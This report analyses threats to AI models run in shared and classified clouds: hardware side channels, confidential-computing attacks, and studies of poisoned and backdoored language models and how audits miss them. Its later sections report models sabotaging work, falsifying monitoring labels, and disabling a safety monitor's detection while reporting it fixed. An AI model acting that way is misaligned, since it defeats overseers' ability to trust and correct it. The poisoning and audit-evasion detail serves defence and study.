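Nvidia issued a security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, notes in an advisory that Rowhammer is a general weakness of memory chips, not specific to Nvidia. TechRadar reported in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* that no patch was available. Lin and colleagues list several possible defences, many of which require hardware changes, but nobody has measured the overhead of the hardware defences on a GPU.

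Both experiments used cards with GDDR6 memory. The largest AI models usually run on data-centre GPUs such as Nvidia's H100, which use high-bandwidth memory instead. Rowhammer affects at least one older version of high-bandwidth memory in specialised test equipment, but neither experiment attacked a GPU with this type of memory. The results therefore show a clear risk to workstation cards, but the risk to frontier models remains uncertain.

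### Watching other customers' GPUs

In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) studied NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection between GPUs. They used their own machine with eight P100 GPUs and a rented Google Cloud machine with eight V100s. When attacker and victim used different GPUs inside one virtual machine, the attacker could identify which of 18 programs the victim was running with an F1 score of almost 98%. (F1 combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of cases the attacker catches.) A covert channel over the same links carried about 70,000 bits a second, with an error rate just under 5%.

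The researchers also found a leak between separate virtual machines, which surprised them. Each machine had its own GPUs, but an unused link still connected the GPUs. By reading traffic counters, the attacker could identify which of 50 cartoon characters the victim was drawing with 3D graphics software, with a score above 88%. The attacker only recognised an item from a known list and did not read the victim's data, but the same approach might identify which of several known models a customer is running.

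Nvidia had already released a driver patch that lets administrators restrict the counters, but the major clouds allowed customers to install whichever driver version they liked, so a spy could choose one without the restriction. A cloud operator could enforce the restriction itself or disable links between different customers' GPUs. Zhang and colleagues also suggest making the GPU's clock less precise, which would make delays harder to measure. The first two measures should affect customers little beyond the loss of some performance-monitoring data. The experiment did not test Nvidia's later generations of links.

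Newer hardware also leaks information between tenants. *PAGE404* (2026) describes leaks on the GH200, which combines an Nvidia main processor and GPU in one package. An operator can divide the GPU into partitions and give each to a different tenant, but the leaks crossed the partitions. They let a spy tell AI workloads apart with about 90% accuracy and estimate the length of the text a language model was processing to within about five tokens (words or parts of words) on average. A covert channel ran at 8,100 bits a second. Information about a tenant's work on the main processor could leak even if the tenant didn't use the GPU.

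Two papers from November 2026 extend this research. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* is about GPUs that share the server's main memory, and *PolicySniff* is about inferring the state of an AI agent that shares a GPU with the attacker.

### What delays and packet sizes reveal about prompts

Some leaks come from the software that serves a model. To avoid repeating work, the server can store its intermediate results and reuse them when a new prompt, even from another user, starts with the same text. The reply then begins sooner, so a user who measures the delay can test guesses about what other people have asked. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of sharing among the security problems of serving many tenants from one system. An operator can keep a separate store for each tenant, but the server then has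 to repeat some work.

An eavesdropper on the network can also learn something without sharing the machine. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether someone who sees only encrypted traffic can tell what a chatbot conversation is about. Chatbots usually send their answers a few words at a time. Encryption hides the words, but not the size of each packet or the time between packets.

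McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, tested 28 models from several companies. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, asked each model every version 100 times, and mixed in up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained a classifier on the traffic from 80 of the versions and tested it on the other 20. For 17 of the models, the classifier scored above 97% on a scale where 100% is perfect. Amazon's Nova Lite leaked the least, with a score of about 71%.

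McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well the method would work if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the target topic. For 17 models, they project that an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of those conversations without a single false alarm. That projection is fragile because the published percentages imply that each test contained only about 2,300 unrelated conversations, and one false alarm among them would have cut the share of correct alerts from 100% to between 1% and 5%. They advise caution about the extrapolation, although they expect attackers with more data to do better. The experiment shows that topics leak, but not that anyone could search a whole country's traffic for them.

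The pair began notifying companies in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had responded with fixes by the end of August, Mistral followed in September and Microsoft in October. Other companies declined or did not reply. The three defences tested all helped only partly:

| Defence | Classifier's score before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each packet | 97.5% to 92.9% | Some extra data |
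| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% to 94.8% | A less smooth reply |
| Adding fake packets | 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

These scores come from versions of GPT-4o mini, on which the defences worked less well than on most models. Sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested. McDonald and Bar Or think adding random text probably makes current versions of the attack impractical, even though the score remains high.

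### Why keys leak more easily than models

The speed of a leak largely determines what an attacker can steal with it. At 1,000 bytes a second, a side channel would reveal a 256-bit encryption key, which is 32 bytes, in about 0.03 seconds. The weights of a large model might total one terabyte, and leaking them at that speed would take about 32 years.

| Speed | 256-bit key | Prompt of 2,000 characters | One terabyte of weights |
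|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bytes a second (VMScape) | 1 second | About 1 minute | About 990 years |
| 1,000 bytes a second (assumed) | 0.03 seconds | 2 seconds | About 32 years |
| 17,000 bytes a second (*Training Solo*) | 0.002 seconds | 0.1 seconds | Just under 2 years |

The figures in the table apply to an attacker who already knows where to look and can read without interruption or errors. Finding the data may take far longer than reading it, as it did in VMScape. A deployed model could also be moved to another server or replaced long before the attacker finished copying it. Side channels therefore threaten keys and prompts far more than whole models.

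A slow leak can still lead to a large theft if it exposes a key to an encrypted copy of the weights and the thief can also reach that copy. Some routes to a model's memory are also much faster than side channels. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CLOAKLM*, describe methods that copy GPU memory at high speed or record everything that passes between a server's processor and its GPUs. These mostly require control of a host machine or physical access to the hardware, so they are more of a risk from the cloud operator's staff than from other tenants. Jain and colleagues also warn that a tenant might reach another's memory over a network that the operator has failed to divide properly.

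### Inside a classified region

To use VMScape or a GPU attack in a classified region, a spy would need to work for one of the agencies or contractors using it, or get malicious code into software they run there. The spy would also have to get the stolen information out of the region, which is much harder for a terabyte of weights than for an encryption key.

The underlying flaws probably also exist in classified regions, because those regions are close copies of commercial clouds. Fixes may also reach them later. VMScape weakened the kind of software separation that DISA accepts between two agencies' secret workloads. AI chips are scarce in classified regions, which gives agencies a reason to share GPUs, and researchers are finding more attacks on shared GPUs.

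Someone can eavesdrop on packets without being on the server, as long as they can observe the network traffic. On a classified network, the eavesdropper would usually be someone who runs or maintains it. The danger is greater when agencies move work to unclassified networks, where an outside observer might learn the topics of their questions even if every message is encrypted.

The most direct defence against other tenants is dedicated hardware, meaning servers that only one customer uses, because most of these attacks depend on sharing a machine. SecurityWeek notes that VMScape cannot exploit a system that runs no untrusted code in its virtual machines. For GPUs, the agency needs the whole group of linked chips to itself, because the cross-machine leak in *NVBleed* passed between GPUs that belonged to different customers. Dedicated hardware leaves capacity idle, and classified regions have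 few AI chips to spare.

Reserving smaller units wastes less but gives weaker protection. Giving each tenant whole processor cores would stop the leaks in *CacheOut* that require two tenants on one core. The partitions in *PAGE404* failed to contain the leak. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are hardware-protected areas meant to keep data even from the machine's operator. They are not a substitute either, because they do not stop most kinds of side channel, according to *TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026).

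Dedicated servers also don't protect against untrusted programs that the agency runs itself. The attack in *GPUThor* that took over the machine works from an ordinary program even when there is only one tenant. An agency with its own servers may still let analysts from several compartments use one copy of a model, and an analyst could then use response times to test guesses about prompts from a compartment they aren't allowed to access. To prevent that, the agency would have to separate the stored results by compartment as well as by tenant.

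## Laboratory tests of hardware that shuts out the cloud operator

Dedicated servers protect a tenant from its neighbours, but not from the cloud operator. On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the hypervisor can read and write all of a virtual machine's memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that such a person could copy the data, take encryption keys or change a running program. Encrypting disks and network connections doesn't prevent this, because the processor needs readable data. With an AI model, that data includes the weights, the question and the answer.

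Cloud companies limit this power with background checks, access audits and divided networks. These measures restrict what staff are allowed to do, but staff keep the same technical power over the machines. An air gap does not remove that power either. Anand Kashyap, chief executive of the security company Fortanix, points out in Federal News Network that an administrator can still log in at a console inside an isolated network.

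A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to keep the cloud operator from reading a tenant's memory. The processor encrypts that memory with a key that the operator's software never receives, and issues a signed attestation report on the software it has loaded. The industry calls this confidential computing. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, while Intel's older SGX protects individual programs. Nvidia brought confidential computing to GPUs with the H100 generation.

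### From power-on to the release of keys

AMD's server chips contain a small separate processor that starts before the operator's software and creates a random key for each virtual machine. It passes the key to the memory controller by a route that the hypervisor cannot use. The H100 has several security processors of its own. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain of checks in which each stage of firmware must carry a valid signature before it can run, so an altered version should not start.

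Once the virtual machine is running, its private data leaves the processor only in encrypted form. The hypervisor still decides where in the server's memory each piece of data goes, so with encryption alone it could swap two pieces or put back an old one without decrypting anything. AMD's chips therefore keep a table of which virtual machine owns each block of memory, and check it when software uses that memory. The operator can still switch the virtual machine off, which the design is not meant to prevent.

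A GPU needs readable data in its own memory. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) notes that Nvidia protects that memory with a firewall rather than encryption. Because the connection between the processor and the GPU passes through equipment the operator controls, the virtual machine encrypts its data and leaves it in shared memory for the GPU to collect and decrypt.

Next, a program inside the virtual machine checks the GPU's signed report on itself, a step called attestation. Each H100 is manufactured with a unique secret key, from which it derives a second key for signing these reports. A report contains 64 records, each with a digital fingerprint (a short code calculated from the contents) of a component such as the firmware. The program confirms that the signature traces back to Nvidia and that Nvidia has not revoked any of the certificates. It then compares the fingerprints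 with Nvidia's published values, and the GPU fails if even one doesn't match. If they all match, the tenant can set the GPU to accept work. The processor produces a similar report on the virtual machine.

The owner of the weights or documents keeps them encrypted and releases the key only after these checks. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a key service, itself inside a TEE, checks the virtual machine, the GPU and finally the AI application. They added the last check because administrators of Kubernetes, widely used software for managing applications, could otherwise enter a protected virtual machine and read its data. The hardware shuts out the hypervisor but not an administrator who enters through the management software, and in a hosted service that administrator may work for the cloud operator.

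### A security study of Nvidia's design

Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University examined how well the H100's protection works in practice. Much of Nvidia's code is closed, so they pieced the design together from patents, open driver code and the messages that pass between components. Their server had AMD processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100s, but its setup could protect only one GPU per virtual machine.

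The researchers tested the firewall by scanning a 16-megabyte window through which the host controls the GPU. They made about 4.2 million reads with protection off, then repeated the scan with it on. The share of reads that returned a non-zero value fell from 7.94% to 0.02%, or 1,042 locations. Nvidia has not published what each of these locations does, so outsiders cannot tell whether leaving them readable is safe.

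Gu and colleagues also identified six routes for data between the virtual machine and the GPU. The route for management commands encrypted their contents but not their labels or queue positions. A malicious host could track when commands ran and might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder some of them. On another route, the time a large transfer took could reveal its size. The researchers reported these problems to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the labels and hiding the timing differences.

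None of these findings exposed a prompt or a model's weights. But both travel through CUDA, Nvidia's closed software for programming GPUs, and the study lists the security of that route as unknown. Of the six routes, this is the most important one for an agency.

Frontier models also need several GPUs working together, which the study could not test. Yin and Wang tested this on Nvidia's newer B300, where tenants can share a server, each with its own group of GPUs. When two protected tenants ran at once, each saw only its own two GPUs. However, the operator's software sets up the switches that connect the GPUs, and attestation does not cover that software or its routing tables. Encryption on the links should limit the harm from misdirected data, but the tenant still has to trust the operator to configure the switches correctly.

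### The cost in speed

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measures how much the protection slows AI models on a server with eight B200 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid ran each workload with the protection on and off, using the same disks and GPUs. The table compares their results with those of two other teams.

| Work | GPU | Loss of throughput |
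|---|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, patched software | B200 | Under 1% |
| Running a large model on four or eight GPUs, tuned software | B200 | About 1.5% or 3% |
| Running a model on one GPU, unpatched software | B200 | 34% to 39% |
| Training a model on eight GPUs | B200 | 10% to 13% |
| Running models, tests by Yin and Wang | B300 | 13% to 27% |
| Running a small model on one GPU, tests by Schambach and colleagues | H200 | 35% to 63% |

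Differences in software explain much of this range. The GPU calculates almost as fast as before, but each instruction from the server takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, each step of the model's output required about 185 instructions, which should add roughly 2.2 milliseconds, and Asad and Grunseid measured 2.28. Software that bundles its instructions avoids most of this delay. On the B300, Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed in one test by changing one setting. Encrypting the traffic between GPUs causes a separate delay, which accounts for the slowdown in training.

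Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang for Phala, so both teams have a commercial interest in the technology. The B300 figures also come mostly from single runs, but the paired tests on the B200 are good evidence that the performance loss can be small. That matters in classified regions, where AI chips are scarce. An agency that loses 35% of its throughput needs about 54% more GPUs to do the same work, compared with about 3% more if it loses 3%.

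### Devices attached to a server's memory

In 2025 researchers disclosed three attacks on the part of this protection that the processor provides. All three use an interposer, a small device that sits between the processor and the server's memory.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Products affected |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV |
| WireTap | About $1,000 | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory |
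| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with newer DDR5 memory, and indirectly Nvidia's GPU protection |

Battering RAM requires only limited physical access to the motherboard, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham. The Hacker News (2025) reports that WireTap mainly threatens secrecy, while Battering RAM mostly threatens integrity. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack that requires both physical access and control of the server's operating system.

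*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same weakness in memory encryption. Until the key changes, the same data at the same address produces the same encrypted result, so repeated values remain recognisable. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel's earlier chips for personal computers did not have this weakness. Intel gave up the stronger encryption to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte.

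The most serious result of TEE.fail is that attestation can be faked. Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from an Intel machine that still counted as fully trusted, and used it to produce valid reports for software running without protection. They also passed Nvidia's check by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer. A compromised machine in one place could therefore make an unprotected machine elsewhere appear safe.

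One defence is to accept reports only from processors known to be in secure places. An agency with a list of the servers in its classified region could do this more easily than a service that accepts machines from anyone. This defence would prevent a machine outside the region from passing as one inside, but would not protect a listed server from someone with access to its memory.

SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations. Intel restated in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that it considers physical attacks of this kind out of scope, and AMD takes the same view. Intel has indicated that an update cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors, so a full repair would require new hardware.

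### Results from 2026

Some newer attacks require only software, so they directly challenge the protections vendors do promise. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which lets a malicious host read and change the memory of virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. It can also forge attestation reports, and Tom's Hardware puts its success rate at 100%. *StackWarp* (2026) describes another software attack on SEV-SNP that breaks the integrity of a protected virtual machine.

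The Hacker News (2026) reports two more attacks on AMD servers, Skyfall and Mior. Both require control of the hypervisor, and Mior also requires control of the BIOS, the software that starts the server. AMD lists fixes dated 12 August and planned to give server makers the remaining updates in November and December. In September, The Hacker News reported DDRop, which breaks both SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX.

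These systems are meant to keep out a rogue administrator at a keyboard, so the software attacks defeat their main purpose. But updates can fix many of these flaws, unlike the weakness in memory encryption. Attestation can also help a tenant refuse a machine that lacks a fix. For example, Nvidia's attestation reports identify the firmware version, and AMD's record whether the machine has passed a check for an earlier memory attack. This doesn't work if the attacker can forge the report, as the Fabricked attack could.

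The operator may also learn a prompt without reading protected memory. *TDXRay* describes how the host inferred users' prompts to a LLaMA model running inside Intel's TDX by monitoring which parts of memory the program used as it converted text into numbers. This is a side channel like those between tenants, but the operator is better placed to exploit it because the hypervisor manages the virtual machine's memory and can interrupt the machine at any time.

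### When the insider works in the data centre

In most clouds, the company that runs the hypervisor also houses the server. Asad and colleagues explain that SEV-SNP is designed to protect against a hostile hypervisor operator, but relies on that same company not to tamper with the running hardware. The chip makers can argue that resisting physical attack is expensive and that the building's owner is better placed to prevent it. *TEE Anchor* supports part of this argument, noting that an attacker must reach the machine to attach an interposer, so closely guarded data centres are harder to attack.

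That is little comfort if the insider already works in the building. KU Leuven warns that the Battering RAM attack could come through data-centre maintenance staff and would leave no trace. Chuang and colleagues say users must trust their cloud, which many customers buy this technology to avoid doing.

Intel and AMD do not promise that their hardware will resist an attacker who can probe memory, but systems built on it do not always take this into account. Schambach and colleagues, for example, include such an attacker in their threat model. An agency buying a system built on this hardware should check whether it claims more protection than the chip makers do.

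The hardware can still reduce the number of people an agency has to trust. A remote administrator may be able to reach many servers from one desk, while a technician has to open the right machine. A region could also ensure that nobody has both physical access and control of the operating system, so TEE.fail would require two insiders working together. The draft SL5 standard requires two authorised people to be present in the most secure areas, which would help against all three attacks.

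### Operators' own designs for removing staff access

Cloud companies can also design their systems to prevent access by their own staff. The best-known example is Amazon's Nitro System, which moves much of the hypervisor's work onto separate hardware that Amazon designs. AWS says that nobody can log in to the underlying servers or read the memory of customers' virtual machines, and that staff must use a limited set of logged commands. In 2023, AWS added a commitment on staff access to its service terms.

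The security firm NCC Group reviewed the Nitro design that year and found no gaps that would compromise AWS's claims. AWS commissioned the review, which is better evidence than the company's word alone. But the review examined only the architecture, so it cannot confirm that a particular machine follows the design today. Attestation can provide some evidence about a machine each time it starts.

The two approaches also require the tenant to trust different companies. With Nitro, the tenant relies on AWS to design the protection and to run the cloud. With a TEE, it relies on Intel, AMD or Nvidia for the protection, so an insider at the cloud company, acting alone, should not be able to weaken the design. The tenant must still trust the chip maker's firmware and signing keys. Asad and colleagues recount that researchers extracted the attestation secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP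 chips, which let them forge attestation reports.

### What attestation can establish about a model

In his Federal News Network article, Kashyap argues that attestation gives officials "a much stronger basis for an authorization decision" than a policy document. His company, Fortanix, sells confidential-computing products, but he is right in a narrow sense, because a valid report from an uncompromised machine is stronger evidence of what software it loaded than a document describing what it should have loaded. He also calls the record "continuously generated", which overstates what the basic hardware provides. AMD's report, for instance, covers the virtual machine's initial state.

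If a model's weights load later, the report supports a claim about them only if the approved software checks their fingerprint, or if the owner encrypts them and releases the key only to that software. Otherwise, the approved software could load the wrong model and the report would still be valid. A fingerprint taken at loading would not detect later changes in memory, such as the bit flips in *GPUHammer*.

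With those checks in place, attestation can show that the approved weights and code were loaded, but not that the weights are free of hidden behaviour. Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior", so a backdoor present when the agency approved the model would pass every later check.

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that trusted hardware can show that an answer came from a particular program and input, or that a document came from a particular source, but not that the source is correct. A model could therefore still give an analyst a wrong answer based on a false document from an approved library.

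A TEE can also make a misbehaving model harder to notice, because the operator's monitoring tools run outside the protected virtual machine and cannot read the model's prompts or answers. An agency that wants to watch for harmful behaviour therefore has to run its own monitoring software inside the virtual machine and include that software in what it approves and attests.

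## Experiments on tampered AI models

Attestation cannot reveal behaviour that someone hid in a model before it was approved. Researchers alter models and then test them to learn how hard it is to plant such behaviour and how often auditors find it.

### Where a model's behaviour can change

A developer trains a model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text by processing an enormous collection of it, much of it from the public web. During fine-tuning, it learns from a smaller set of chosen examples how to answer questions and refuse harmful requests. The company that offers the finished model then adds standing instructions and often a safety filter, a separate program that checks questions and answers. Serving software loads the model's weights and runs the system. Someone could change the model's behaviour at any of these points.

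| Point | Who can reach it |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Anyone who can publish text online, data suppliers and the developer's staff |
| Fine-tuning data | The developer's staff, contractors who write examples and, if the developer trains on feedback, ordinary users |
| Stored weights | Administrators at the developer and the cloud operator, and whoever carries the files into a classified region |
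| Standing instructions | The developer, the agency or contractor that builds the application, and operator staff who run the service |
| Safety filter | Whoever trains it, supplies its training data or controls its settings |
| Serving software | The operator's engineers and the outside programmers whose code it includes |

Pretraining data is the easiest point for an outsider to reach. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recount that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that users could then bypass the model's safety rules. But an outsider cannot control whether such text survives the developer's filters. Tampering with fine-tuning data gives an attacker more control but usually requires inside access. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less strictly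 because they associate poisoning with the public web.

Crude damage to stored weights, such as random noise, causes a sudden drop in performance that the developer should notice. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a swap, in which someone trains a poisoned version separately and replaces the real one with it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that a model file can also carry ordinary malware, which runs when someone loads the model. Malware scanners are the first defence against that.

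Changing a model's standing instructions requires no training. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used those instructions to tell a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, and it wrote plans to delete test files under the guise of tidying up code. Safety filters are also models, so poisoned data can affect them too. In April 2026 Anthropic published a study of when testers who see only a filter's inputs and outputs can miss a backdoor planted through its fine-tuning data.

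A misaligned model that helps build its successor could also tamper with the successor's training. Banerjee and Aarne judged in June 2026 that models probably could not yet do this. Their judgement may not hold for long, because a month later Anthropic described cases in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code and falsified the labels used to monitor other AI systems.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

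Researchers had usually measured poison as a percentage of the training data, which implies that an attacker needs far more of it for a larger model. In October 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues, tested that assumption. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights). Larger models got more text, as is normal. The team mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

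The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the team taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how effective a given number of poisoned examples was.

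Souly and colleagues tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, so Banerjee and Aarne go further than the experiment when they take it to suggest that a small number of samples can poison a model of any size. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that every commercial model goes through. When they continued pretraining on clean text, a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, slowly weakened. In Anthropic's 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiment, backdoors survived safety training, but the researchers had planted them after pretraining.

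Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to teach a model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) compared a simple backdoor with a secret loyalty. Their loyal models encourage violence or sabotage that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already holds suitable extreme views. A 7-billion-parameter model learned a fixed response to a fixed phrase within 900 examples. The loyalty took about 60,000 training conversations and still appeared in only about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it. The figure of 250 documents therefore does not apply to backdoors in general, and the behaviour an intelligence service would want is probably closer to the loyalty.

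### When clean data strengthens the poison

In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, clean data made little difference to how well the poison worked. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which the poison hardly worked until they mixed it with clean data. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy trained on those lists alone never answered in German. After they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

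Three other experiments followed the same design. In one, the poisoned data was a set of obsolete bird names, and the model began to answer like someone from the 19th century. In another, it was examples of cheating on tasks, and the model became more misaligned in general.

| Hidden behaviour | Rate with poison alone | Rate with poison and clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
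| Answering like a person from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreading marked handwritten digits as 7 (a small image model) | 9.8% | 60.5% |

All the rates are for inputs that contain the trigger. Without it, the models behaved almost normally.

Clarke and colleagues offer a statistical explanation. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so the model mostly links the German to the task. The clean examples contain the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In their formula, the share of the behaviour that appears when a question contains the trigger is

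L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises that to about 76%. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and adding more of it changes nothing. The formula fits the general pattern of the results, but it can't explain why a very large number of poisoned examples sometimes works without clean ones.

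These experiments show that a developer who buys data from several suppliers and trains a test model on each batch separately can miss a backdoor that appears once the batches are combined. In the German experiment, removing the names from all the examples eliminated the effect in all nine settings tested. Clarke and colleagues therefore suggest removing marks that identify the data's source before mixing the batches, though they have not tested this as a defence. Apart from the image model, they used only two small models and studied fine-tuning, not pretraining.

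### Screening the training data

Reading the lists of numbers would not have exposed the tampering either, since the lists contained no German. Banerjee and Aarne describe another experiment, Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoning even with full knowledge of how it worked. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic also showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

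Screening training data works better when the poison is explicit. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each of their training sets. In the set where 12.5% of the data was poisoned, the model gave seven conversations its highest rating for concern, and five of those were poisoned. In the set where about 3% was poisoned, it gave three conversations that rating, and one was poisoned. A random 100 conversations from the first set should contain about 12 poisoned ones, so the model probably gave more than half of them a lower rating. But finding one is enough to start an investigation, and a developer can screen far more than 100 conversations. An agency usually cannot do this screening itself, because developers rarely share their training data.

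### Searching a finished model for a trigger

An agency or cloud operator that holds the weights can search them for signs of a backdoor. Microsoft built a scanner that does this and needs no prior information about the trigger or the hidden behaviour. Microsoft found that backdoored models tend to reproduce fragments of the data used to poison them, that they process a trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and that they often respond to an incomplete trigger. The scanner uses these patterns to collect likely fragments and rank them as possible triggers.

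The scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With only 13 clean models, the result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. The scanner was also tested on six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, and it reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of them. The largest model in the tests had 14 billion parameters. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one of several layers of defence.

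Another method looks for the subject of a trigger instead of its exact wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests it on a Llama model with a backdoor that responds to a tag containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment first, although none of them set off the backdoor. The ranking gives an auditor a useful lead, but an auditor who tried only those phrases would see the model behave normally.

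If nobody finds the trigger, the operator may still catch the backdoor when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple detectors, which read a model's internal activity, scored above 99% at recognising when laboratory models were about to misbehave, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. An operator would have to run such a detector continuously alongside the model. Lamerton and Roger note that it is still unknown whether the detectors would work on a model trained to evade them.

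### Blind audits

Auditors can also question a model and watch what it does, which is sometimes called black-box testing when they see only its inputs and outputs. The results depend heavily on what the auditors already know. Lamerton and Roger tried five such techniques on their loyal models, with 30 answers for each combination of technique, model and level of knowledge. The techniques detected nothing unless the auditor knew which politician the model favoured, even when the auditor knew what kind of conversation would trigger the loyalty. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best technique exposed the loyalty in 17% of answers.

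In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of behaviours. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained it not to admit the behaviour. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated every version 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

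With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best tool raised that to 58.0%. This tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model then continued as plain text. Tools that read or altered a model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best tools that needed only inputs and outputs. On the models hardest to audit, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

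Ten guesses is generous, and because every model had a hidden behavior, the benchmark does not measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. However, the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which often misread the evidence or never used the tool that would have supplied it. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of the tools.

The test by Treutlein and colleagues comes closest to testing a frontier model in real use. They prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work. A researcher who did not know which versions had been trained to sabotage had two hours to study the results of about 2,100 automated test conversations. He classified all five correctly and put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs. In one conversation, a model asked to repair a crashed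 safety monitor disabled the monitor's detection functions and reported that the monitor was fixed.

On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It recorded clear evidence against the other two, but the averages and overall summary didn't show it. The two honest versions also behaved more erratically than Anthropic's released models, which made the comparison harder. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide, and one wrote about its secret goal in its reasoning. The experiment is good evidence that a careful person can catch an open saboteur, but it provides little evidence about catching one that conceals itself.

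### What fingerprints and signatures establish

A model file's fingerprint changes if anyone alters even one weight. Suppose a data seller plants a backdoor in March, and an agency tests the model, approves it and records its fingerprint in June. If a technician installs an altered copy in September, the fingerprints will not match and the agency will know that something has changed. But fingerprint checks will not reveal the March backdoor, because it was already in the model when the agency recorded the fingerprint.

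A developer can also sign the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file came from that developer and that nobody has altered it since. When a model moves into a classified region, the agency therefore does not need to trust everyone who handled the file on the way. The signature does not protect against an insider at the developer who changes the model before the company signs it, or who obtains the secret key.

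Banerjee and Aarne think that signing models is the most promising defence against swapped models. They suggest that developers sign the copies they save during training and verify where each one came from. Those records could show at which stage someone replaced a model. They would not reveal poisoned data, because a model trained on it would still come from the developer's own training process and carry a genuine signature.

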